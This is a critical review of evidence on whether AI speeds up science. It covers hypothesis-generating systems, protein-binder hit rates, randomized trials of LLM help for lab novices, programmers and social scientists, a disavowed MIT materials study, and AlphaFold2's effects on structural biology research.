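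For the third test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread among different species of bacteria. His group had found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's answer, that the DNA picks up tails from various viruses that infect bacteria. Using an unpublished answer is a good way to test for copying, but *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group, which described this DNA taking viral tails. Penadés told the magazine that the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

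News reports contrasted the system's two days with the decade Penadés's group had spent on the problem, but that decade included the experiments that showed the idea was right. The system only proposed the idea, along with several alternatives that someone would have had to rule out.

Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyzes experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiment. In 2025, FutureHouse's researchers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear waste and listed drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments on cultured human cells. In the first round, a drug that blocks the enzyme ROCK looked promising. The next round found a better ROCK blocker, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin then proposed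 an experiment on gene activity, which suggested how the drug might work.

FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. That may be true of the exact pairing, but Zandi and colleagues had linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, in work mostly on the wet form. Ripasudil is already used in people, which could shorten the path to a trial but does not show that it preserves sight. Ripasudil made cultured cells clear more waste, but this is a much earlier stage of testing than the Phase 3 trial that the AI-discovered drug rentosertib has reached.

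Kosmos, which FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific released in November 2025, analyzes data and reads papers but does no laboratory work. Researchers give it a dataset and a goal, and it runs for up to 12 hours before writing a report. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79% of them accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements about data analysis and 82% for statements from the literature. It was only 58% for statements that interpreted the two together, which are the ones users most want because most of a discovery's value lies in interpretation.

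Edison presented seven findings from Kosmos. Three reproduced results that human teams had already reached, and Edison described the other four as new. Collaborators estimated that a typical long run did work that would have taken them about six months. No team did the same work without Kosmos for comparison, and the estimate doesn't count the time needed to find errors in the report. Four in ten interpretations are wrong, so a reader who can't tell which ones has to check them all.

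Published successes of this kind also come from an unknown number of attempts. Suppose 2% of the drugs in a collection have some effect in a certain cell test, and 20 laboratories each try five drugs suggested by an AI system. Even if the system picks no better than chance, there is an 87% chance that at least one laboratory will find a working drug. If only the successful laboratories publish, readers will see only the successes. The successes above may well be better than luck, but checking this requires knowing how many suggestions were tested and the hit rate of another way of choosing drugs.

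### Protein designs and their baselines

Both numbers are available more often in protein design than in other fields. The usual task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. Designing a binder is an early step in developing some drugs. A laboratory can make hundreds of designs and test which ones bind.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported proteins that bind five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the designs to test, and the protein company Onava made and tested them. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound a single target, IL-17A, while only three bound IL-7Rα and one bound TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), a Japanese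 news report.

In the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, researchers tested 95 designs for each of five targets and reported an overall hit rate of 19%. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), makes this comparison and notes that IL-7Rα was in both sets of targets. OpenAI correctly explains that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding, so the two rates are little evidence of which model designs better. A fair test would send both models' designs for the same targets through the same filter and laboratory.

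GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. This is useful for improving a drug candidate, but the new versions kept most of the original protein, which helped them bind.

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger test that Anthropic ran with its Claude models. It reports hit rates of 22% to 35%, depending on the setup, against a typical 10% to 15%. Claude chose and ran existing specialized tools, including a newer version of RFdiffusion. Two outside laboratories made every design as delivered, so nobody could drop the weak ones after seeing early results. On the target RBX1, Anthropic could compare Claude with the entrants in a recent open competition.

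| Designer | Target | Designs tested | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 with specialized models | Five targets | 322 | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | Five targets | About 475 (95 per target) | 19% |
| Claude with specialized models | 15 targets | 1,320 | 26.8% |
| Claude with specialized models | RBX1 | 90 | 31% |
| Open competition | RBX1 | 245 | 3.7% |
| Six AI agents at a hackathon | TREM2 | 35 | 34% |
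| Human designers at a hackathon | TREM2 | 65 | 38% |

Success depends as much on the target as on the designer. In the competitions, people's designs succeeded about ten times as often on TREM2 as on RBX1, so a system can look very good or very poor depending on the target. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports hit rates of "up to 63.5%" for a specialized tool in a campaign that covered 133 targets, but the highest rate in such a large campaign doesn't show what the average was.

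Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* that none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it. Adaptyv Bio, which did some of the testing, excluded another target because the measurements were poor, probably due to the target protein clumping together. Counting that target as a failure would change Claude's record from 14 of 15 targets to 14 of 16, so the exclusion matters little here, though it could change the conclusion of a smaller study.

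The comparison on RBX1 is the strongest evidence in the table that an AI system outperformed people. The gap is far too large to be chance, and Claude's best binder also held its target more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winning entry. The cause of the gap is less clear. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, points out that Claude may have had better tools than the entrants, and could have looked up which methods had worked on the targets because they were all well known. He doubts that extra computing power explains the gap, because leading groups use similar amounts.

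Claude also worked from about 16,000 words of instructions that a protein design expert had prepared. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, considers these instructions perhaps the most interesting part of the release, and thinks the real advance is that people outside the field can now run the specialized tools using plain language. If so, specialists should be compared with other specialists who have the same tools and instructions, and newcomers with newcomers who don't have Claude, but an open competition provides neither comparison.

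The TREM2 hackathon came closer to a fair comparison, since people and AI agents designed for the same target. Thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context* reports that 12 of the agents' 35 designs bound (34%), compared with 25 of the human designers' 65 (38%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Claude later reached a binding rate of 80% on the same target, but by then the earlier results were available to learn from.

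### From hit rates to time saved

To show AI's contribution, a check would have to fix the targets, the number of designs and the definition of success before anyone saw a result. It would also have to include designs by specialists and by an older program, all labelled with code numbers so that the laboratory staff couldn't tell who or what had produced each one. Controlled comparisons of AI and human research ideas also hide authorship from the judges. Someone other than the developer would search for earlier work, including related work that isn't an exact match. A search for "ripasudil" and "dry macular degeneration" would miss the older work on ROCK, just as a search for one of GNoME's formulas misses the known crystal it resembles.

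Even this test would measure hit rates, not time. Anthropic gave Claude 24 to 48 hours per session for a job that it says has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. This suggests a large speed-up on this task, though nobody timed specialists on the same targets with the same tools.

The higher hit rate may save less time than it appears to. At Claude's rate on RBX1, a laboratory needs to test about eight designs for a 95% chance of at least one binder, if each succeeds or fails independently. At the competition's rate, it needs about 80. A standard plate has 96 wells, so either set fits on one plate, and the laboratory could find its first binder in the same week. The better designs save most of the cost of making and testing proteins. They also save time if the laboratory can't test 80 designs at once, or if it needs many binders to find one that is also stable, safe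 and specific to its target.

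## Controlled experiments with researchers

Randomized controlled trials provide what Anthropic's test of protein design lacked, a fair comparison with similar work done without AI.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026). Biosecurity researchers wanted to know whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work, since people can misuse the same skills.

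*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning their group. They then worked alone for eight weeks on five standard molecular biology tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and growing cells. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructor or protocol. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came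 from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and two more completions would have put the LLM group ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

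The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that LLMs were useless.

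Most of the secondary outcomes favored the LLM group. In the LLM group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and the usual two-sided tests would roughly double them. Restricting the comparison to regular attendees could also bring back a selection effect, because attendance came after randomization. The LLM group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

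After seeing the low completion rates, they also combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

In one task, participants had to choose the right materials for assembling DNA. The LLM group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group, which would have counted as a speed-up if only that time had been measured. But the LLM group was no more likely to request the right materials, because the models often got the details wrong.

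There are several plausible reasons why o3's expert-level scores did not turn into expert-level help. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Growing cells also takes skills that are easier to pick up by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Some participants made little use of the models' capabilities, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The trial included no trained biologists, who might gain much more from the same models.

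### Programmers who expected to save time

Much of research is now programming, which is easier to time than laboratory work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers of large open-source projects listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, each taking about two hours. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers had an average of five years of experience on their projects. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

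Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Because the interval comes close to zero, the trial is stronger evidence against a large speedup than for a real slowdown. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, while economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

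After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so can't compare the two times directly. This is a reason to be careful with time savings that researchers report themselves.

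Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, where a tool that lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project could help least. They also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that measured productivity in lines of code would have reported a large gain.

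These results are now mainly of historical interest, because coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The estimated task speed-up was 1.22 for the original developers and 1.04 for the new ones, compared with 0.84 in the first trial.

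METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the jobs where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two hours, saving 45% of the total time. If the developer enters only the first five jobs in the trial, to avoid the risk of having to do the others by hand, the measured saving will be 10%. The comparison is still fair for the jobs entered, because chance decides which of them get AI.

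Other problems made the follow-up harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble saying how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* re-analyzed the data and tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high figure. The estimate is useful for judging how large the bias might be, but it depends on guesses about tasks that nobody timed.

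METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive trials, and assigning whole developers rather than single tasks to work with or without AI. Its staff have also tried to estimate the effect of AI without running a trial. In METR (2026), an AI model read 5,305 records of seven employees working with Claude Code and estimated how long the tasks would have taken by hand. The implied time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real effect. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code. In the first trial, developers wrote much more code with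 AI but took longer to finish.

### Research ideas before and after the work

A trial can also randomize the ideas that researchers work on. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from people and from an LLM in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting LLMs, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another LLM rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that the writing would not reveal their source, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind.

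The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 vs. 4.84 out of 10), a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI's ideas as slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the researchers came up with their idea for the study, spent about five and a half hours on it, and ranked it around the middle of their past ideas, so the study did not compare the AI with their best ideas. The AI generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and picked the most promising. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, which fits the later finding that different models tend to propose similar hypotheses.

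When half of the reviewers sorted ideas into the best and worst, the other half agreed 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. An average over many such reviews can still reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, but the reviews are unreliable for choosing a particular idea.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how good the ideas were by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea from their preferred topics. The AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

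| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but these final differences are not statistically significant when each project counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, they are significant on every measure except novelty. Counting by project is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

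Luck in the first round of reviews probably exaggerates how much further the scores fell for AI ideas than for human ideas. On paper, the 24 AI ideas in this trial had scored 6.0 for effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The 19 human ideas had scored 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas. Because the reviewers were so inconsistent, unusually high scores would tend to fall in a second review regardless of the experiments' results. Measured from the full-group averages, effectiveness fell by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and about 0.3 for the human ideas, which is still a clear gap but smaller than the one in the table.

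The written reviews help explain this result. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did and also noticed weaknesses that are hard to see in a proposal, such as a missing comparison with older methods or heavy computing requirements. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

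For most of the measures, an idea's score on paper correlated only weakly with its score after the work was done. AI ideas that were rated more exciting on paper even tended to be rated somewhat less exciting as finished projects. A laboratory that uses such ratings to choose what to test is relying on a poor predictor, so generating more ideas will help it very little. Getting a better answer takes a lot of work, about 4,400 hours for these 43 projects. The projects also covered only prompting methods and an LLM from 2024, so we can't tell from them how good a current model's ideas are.

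### The materials study that MIT disavowed

None of these trials looked at scientists doing their ordinary jobs over a long period, or followed their work as far as a product. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), which appeared in November 2024, seemed to do both. It described a large US company that introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists, in three waves starting in May 2022. The order in which teams got the tool was supposedly random. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

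People studying AI and science had wanted a study with this design. The participants were professionals working on their own projects, so the results would apply to real research more directly than results from students. Comparing teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it would deal with selection effects, and since every team would get it eventually, fewer would have a reason to refuse. The paper also followed the materials through to patents and prototypes, which would show how much of an early gain remains at later stages. A gain that shrinks from 44% to 17% is about what believers in bottlenecks would expect, which may have made the numbers easier to accept.

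On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Toner-Rodgers, who had been a doctoral student there, was no longer at MIT. The university did not publish the findings of its internal review, citing student privacy law. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanked in the paper for their guidance, said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

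By then the figures had spread well beyond the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* among the outlets that cited it, and says the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also referred to it. Acemoglu and Autor went public because they worried about its influence on projections of what AI will do for science. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn, but understood that only an author could formally request this, and Toner-Rodgers had not yet done so. Withdrawing a preprint does not correct the articles and reports that already quote it, so readers may still come across the 44% figure, or the claim that output rose by 81% among the best scientists, without a warning. Neither figure is evidence about AI, so they do not show that its effect is small either.

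### Trials with working researchers

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports a trial with a similar aim. Anthropic randomly gave 400 social scientists who had never adopted a coding agent two months of free access to its own, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the US and Canada, including 248 who already used coding agents and were followed separately.

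The researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They did not submit or post significantly more papers, and their work did not score higher on quality. This mixed result is more believable because Anthropic sells the tool and would have benefited from a better one.

The 248 existing users of coding agents produced more research than non-users, and an automated LLM grader gave their work higher marks. Anyone who compared only these two groups would have concluded that coding agents lead to more and better research, but neither advantage appeared within six months when access to the tool was randomly assigned. The difference may be a selection effect, with early adopters more productive to begin with, although they had also had more time to learn the tools.

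The trial probably understates how much coding agents help the people who use them, because participants given access did not have to use it and the control group could get AI elsewhere. In the group with free access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For data analysis the figures were 42% and 35%, and for checking whether results hold up under other assumptions, 39% and 28%. The two groups therefore differed much less in AI use than in access to Claude Code. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists in the survey also doubled, from 20% in March to 40% in October.

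Six months is also too short to show how many of the extra projects will be finished, and a count of new projects doesn't measure this. Some may become papers in 2027 or 2028. Others may never be finished, if coding agents make it easy to start an analysis but don't reduce the thinking and writing the researcher has to do.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller intervention in a much larger experiment. In 2024, the researchers emailed authors AI-written feedback on about 15,500 randomly chosen preprints and sent nothing about a similar number. Over the next month, the papers that received feedback had 12.55% more revisions. This amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. Because the control group received no email, a reminder that the paper existed might have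 prompted some of the revisions.

The increase was clearest among authors outside English-speaking countries, at about 20%, and among those early in their careers. Both groups may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments, which could explain the pattern. Authors who received feedback also used slightly more AI-generated text in their papers over the following year. The researchers did not measure whether the revised papers were more accurate or more useful. In an exploratory analysis of the edits, authors who received feedback appeared to make more substantive changes.

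### What ends before the results arrive

A well-run trial is the best evidence available on whether a tool changed how people did a particular task. Without a trial, people can badly misjudge the effect, as the programmers did when they believed they had saved 20% of their time. However, all of these trials stop measuring early in the process of getting from a question to a validated result.

| Experiment | What chance decided | Last outcome measured | Time covered |
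|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Whether a beginner had LLMs | Completed laboratory tasks | 8 weeks |
| Becker and colleagues | Whether a task allowed AI | Finished code | About 2 hours per task |
| Si and colleagues | Which idea a researcher carried out | Reviewers' scores | Up to 3 months |
| Anthropic | Who got Claude Code | Projects, papers and their quality | 6 months |

Open-source code comes closest to a downstream outcome, because other developers review it and people use it soon afterward. In the other trials, replication or practical use would come years later, if at all. Running a trial for longer would only partly solve this, because participants leave and the control group starts using AI anyway.

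The tools also change during the trial. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's beginners were in the laboratory. According to METR, setting up and running that trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Time and staff were bigger obstacles than money, since one well-known biology benchmark cost even more, at $2.9 million. But a benchmark can be rerun on a new model within days, while repeating a trial requires new participants.

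People may need longer than a trial lasts to learn how to use AI well. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which is some evidence that practice doesn't help quickly, but weaker evidence about gains that depend on reorganizing a whole project around agents. Hong and colleagues gave beginners four hours of training. Over the eight weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

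AI may also change which projects researchers choose, which is especially hard to measure. METR had its developers list their tasks before the coin flip so that AI couldn't affect the choice of task. This makes the comparison fair but excludes projects that people would take on only because AI made them possible. Some developers in the follow-up said they now used agents to attempt different kinds of tasks. A social scientist might likewise use AI to analyze 50 years of parliamentary records that nobody would have coded by hand. A trial of fixed tasks would leave that project out, and a count of new projects would weight it the same as a routine one.

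## AlphaFold as a natural experiment

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 became available to a whole field at once, and economists have followed its effects for several years, much longer than any of the randomized trials lasted. Access to AlphaFold2 was not randomly assigned, so the evidence depends on finding a good comparison.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from the DNA, but finding the shape used to require an experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that one structure takes months to years of work and costs about $100,000 or more. Many attempts also fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, note that a large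 US program selected thousands of proteins between 2000 and 2017 and obtained a structure for fewer than 3% of them. After five decades, laboratories had solved about 130,000 different structures, less than 0.1% of known proteins.

To predict the shape, AlphaFold2 compares the protein's sequence with related ones from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, and many such clues narrow down the possible shapes. AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

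Every two years, researchers hold a blind test in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Up to 2016, the winning programs rarely scored above 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level at which the judges considered a prediction as good as an experimental structure.

### The release in July 2021

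In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the code and put about 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, including almost all human proteins. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

Economists like this event for three reasons. AlphaFold2's accuracy surprised the field, so few researchers could have planned for it, although they heard about it eight months before the release. Anyone could download a structure, so access didn't depend on a laboratory's budget or skill with AI. The task AlphaFold2 might take over is also unusually clear, whereas a chatbot might help with almost anything.

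The release is useful for comparison mainly because it added a lot of information about some proteins and little about others. Laboratories had known the shape of hemoglobin for decades, so its prediction was mostly redundant. For proteins whose shape nobody had determined, the prediction was the first detailed picture.

### Laboratory work before and after

Hill and Stein first looked at whether predictions had replaced experiments. Structural biologists must deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), to publish. After removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Laboratories deposited them at the same rate before and after AlphaFold's July 2021 release, or perhaps slightly faster afterward. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected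 after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing such work at a similar rate.

This part of the study has no control group. Better electron microscopes and the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic may have raised the number of structures while AlphaFold2 lowered it, or the reverse. The flat count therefore rules out a collapse in experimental work, but AlphaFold2 may still have caused a moderate gain or loss.

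One reason to keep doing experiments is that the predictions contain errors. Berkeley Lab reports that even the highest-confidence predictions have about twice the error of a good experimental structure, and that about 10% of them have errors large enough to make the affected parts useless for drug discovery. AlphaFold2 also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug researcher may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached. Hill and Stein mention that structural biologists may also continue because they have spent their careers learning to do these experiments, and that those with tenure can do so even if the results are no longer worth the cost.

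AlphaFold2 did change how laboratories determine protein structures. About three quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier with a similar structure to start from, called a template. Before 2021, the template had to come from an earlier experiment, so researchers studying an unusual protein often had none.

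Predicted structures filled this gap. Among proteins with no detectable resemblance to a solved one, the share that researchers solved with a template rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. Among proteins with close solved relatives, the share was already above 90% and rose by only five to seven points. By early 2024, more than half of the template-based structures of proteins without a close solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% for proteins that had one. The timing and the pattern make it hard to think of another cause.

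A template probably saves time, but Hill and Stein did not measure how much. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* (2026), an article from Hill's university, nevertheless says that the tools let scientists "make faster discoveries". The PDB would allow a partial test, because it records when researchers collected their data and when they deposited the structure, a median of 11 months later. If that gap shrank after 2021 only for proteins without close solved relatives, that would be direct evidence of a task speed-up. The test would not cover the time spent growing the crystal, which comes before data collection and which a template does not shorten.

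### Papers on newly covered proteins

The stronger part of the study is about scientists who use protein structures in other research. In one example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilization but did not know how it recognizes sperm. The predicted shape of another protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that it joins two others on the sperm to form the part that the egg protein recognizes. Experiments supported the idea, and the team published it in *Cell* in 2024.

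To find out whether such work became more common, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database in which biologists list the important papers on each of about 570,000 proteins. They kept the 546,646 proteins that had received a prediction. Of these, the 43,855 (8%) that already had an experimental structure formed the control group, and the other 502,791 formed the treated group. Hill and Stein left out papers that report a structure and followed the rest from 2017 to 2024. In their main measure, a paper about eight proteins counts as one eighth of a paper for each protein.

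The two groups start far apart. Between 2017 and 2020, there were about 625 papers a year for every 1,000 solved proteins but only 43 for every 1,000 unsolved ones. With such a gap, the groups would hardly have gained or lost the same number of papers without AlphaFold2, as difference-in-differences usually assumes. Hill and Stein assume instead that both would have changed by the same percentage. Their model for the expected number of papers on a protein in a given year is, in simplified form,

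expected papers = exp(α + λU + τP + κUP)

where U is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 for a solved one, and P is 1 from 2022 onward and 0 before. The term λ captures the permanent gap between the groups, and τ captures the change that affects both. The effect of interest is κ, the extra change for unsolved proteins. In terms of the four averages,

exp(κ) = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before)

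Hill and Stein estimate κ at 0.201 and τ at −0.497. The table applies these estimates to the averages for 2017 to 2020.

| Papers a year per 1,000 proteins | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (control) | 625 | 380 | 0.61 |
| Unsolved (treated) | 43 | 32 | 0.74 |

Dividing 0.74 by 0.61 gives about 1.22, so research on unsolved proteins rose by 22% relative to research on solved ones. Subtracting the changes in paper counts would give a nonsensical estimate. The number of papers fell by 245 for solved proteins and by 11 for unsolved ones, so AlphaFold2 would appear to have added 234 papers to a group that started with 43.

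Other ways of counting papers give 16% and 25%. The effect grew over time, reaching 35% to 40% in 2024. If Hill and Stein also count a protein as solved when a fairly distant relative has been solved, the estimates fall to between 7% and 17%. Before 2021, the two groups followed similar trends, which makes the assumption of equal percentage changes more believable.

The counts fell in both groups, probably in large part because the curators had not yet added many recent papers. The comparison corrects for this delay if it is the same for both groups. But a curator with limited time might first add papers on proteins with little information in the database, and these are mostly unsolved ones. That would create a relative rise for unsolved proteins in the latest years without any change in research. Repeating the analysis in a few years, when the lists for 2022 to 2024 are complete, would settle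 this.

Hill and Stein also checked whether the papers cite AlphaFold. By 2024, about 2% of all the protein papers did, and the rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins than for papers on solved ones. This difference is consistent with AlphaFold2 contributing to the rise, but few papers cite it. A 35% increase means that about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins are extra, while at most about 3% of all papers on unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold. Many researchers may use a prediction without citing it, or follow up on someone else's paper that used one. Unless these cases are very common, something other than AlphaFold2 explains part of the rise.

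A second comparison avoids some of these problems. AlphaFold's database omits proteins below a minimum length, so Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins just above the cutoff with those just below it. Research rose much more on the proteins with predictions, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the main result but provides almost no information about its size.

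### More research or different research

The 22% rise in work on unsolved proteins is relative to work on solved ones, so it could have happened without any increase in the total number of papers. Before the release, biologists published about 27,000 papers a year on solved proteins and 21,000 on unsolved ones. Suppose they had switched 2,400 of these papers, about 5% of the total, from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Work on unsolved proteins would have risen by 11% and work on solved ones would have fallen by 9%, a relative rise of 22%.

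If researchers leave solved proteins to work on newly predicted ones, AlphaFold2 has also changed the control group, and the comparison counts each move twice, as a loss for the solved proteins and a gain for the predicted ones. The design can't separate this shift from a real increase in research. Hill and Stein are careful to describe only a shift in the direction of research.

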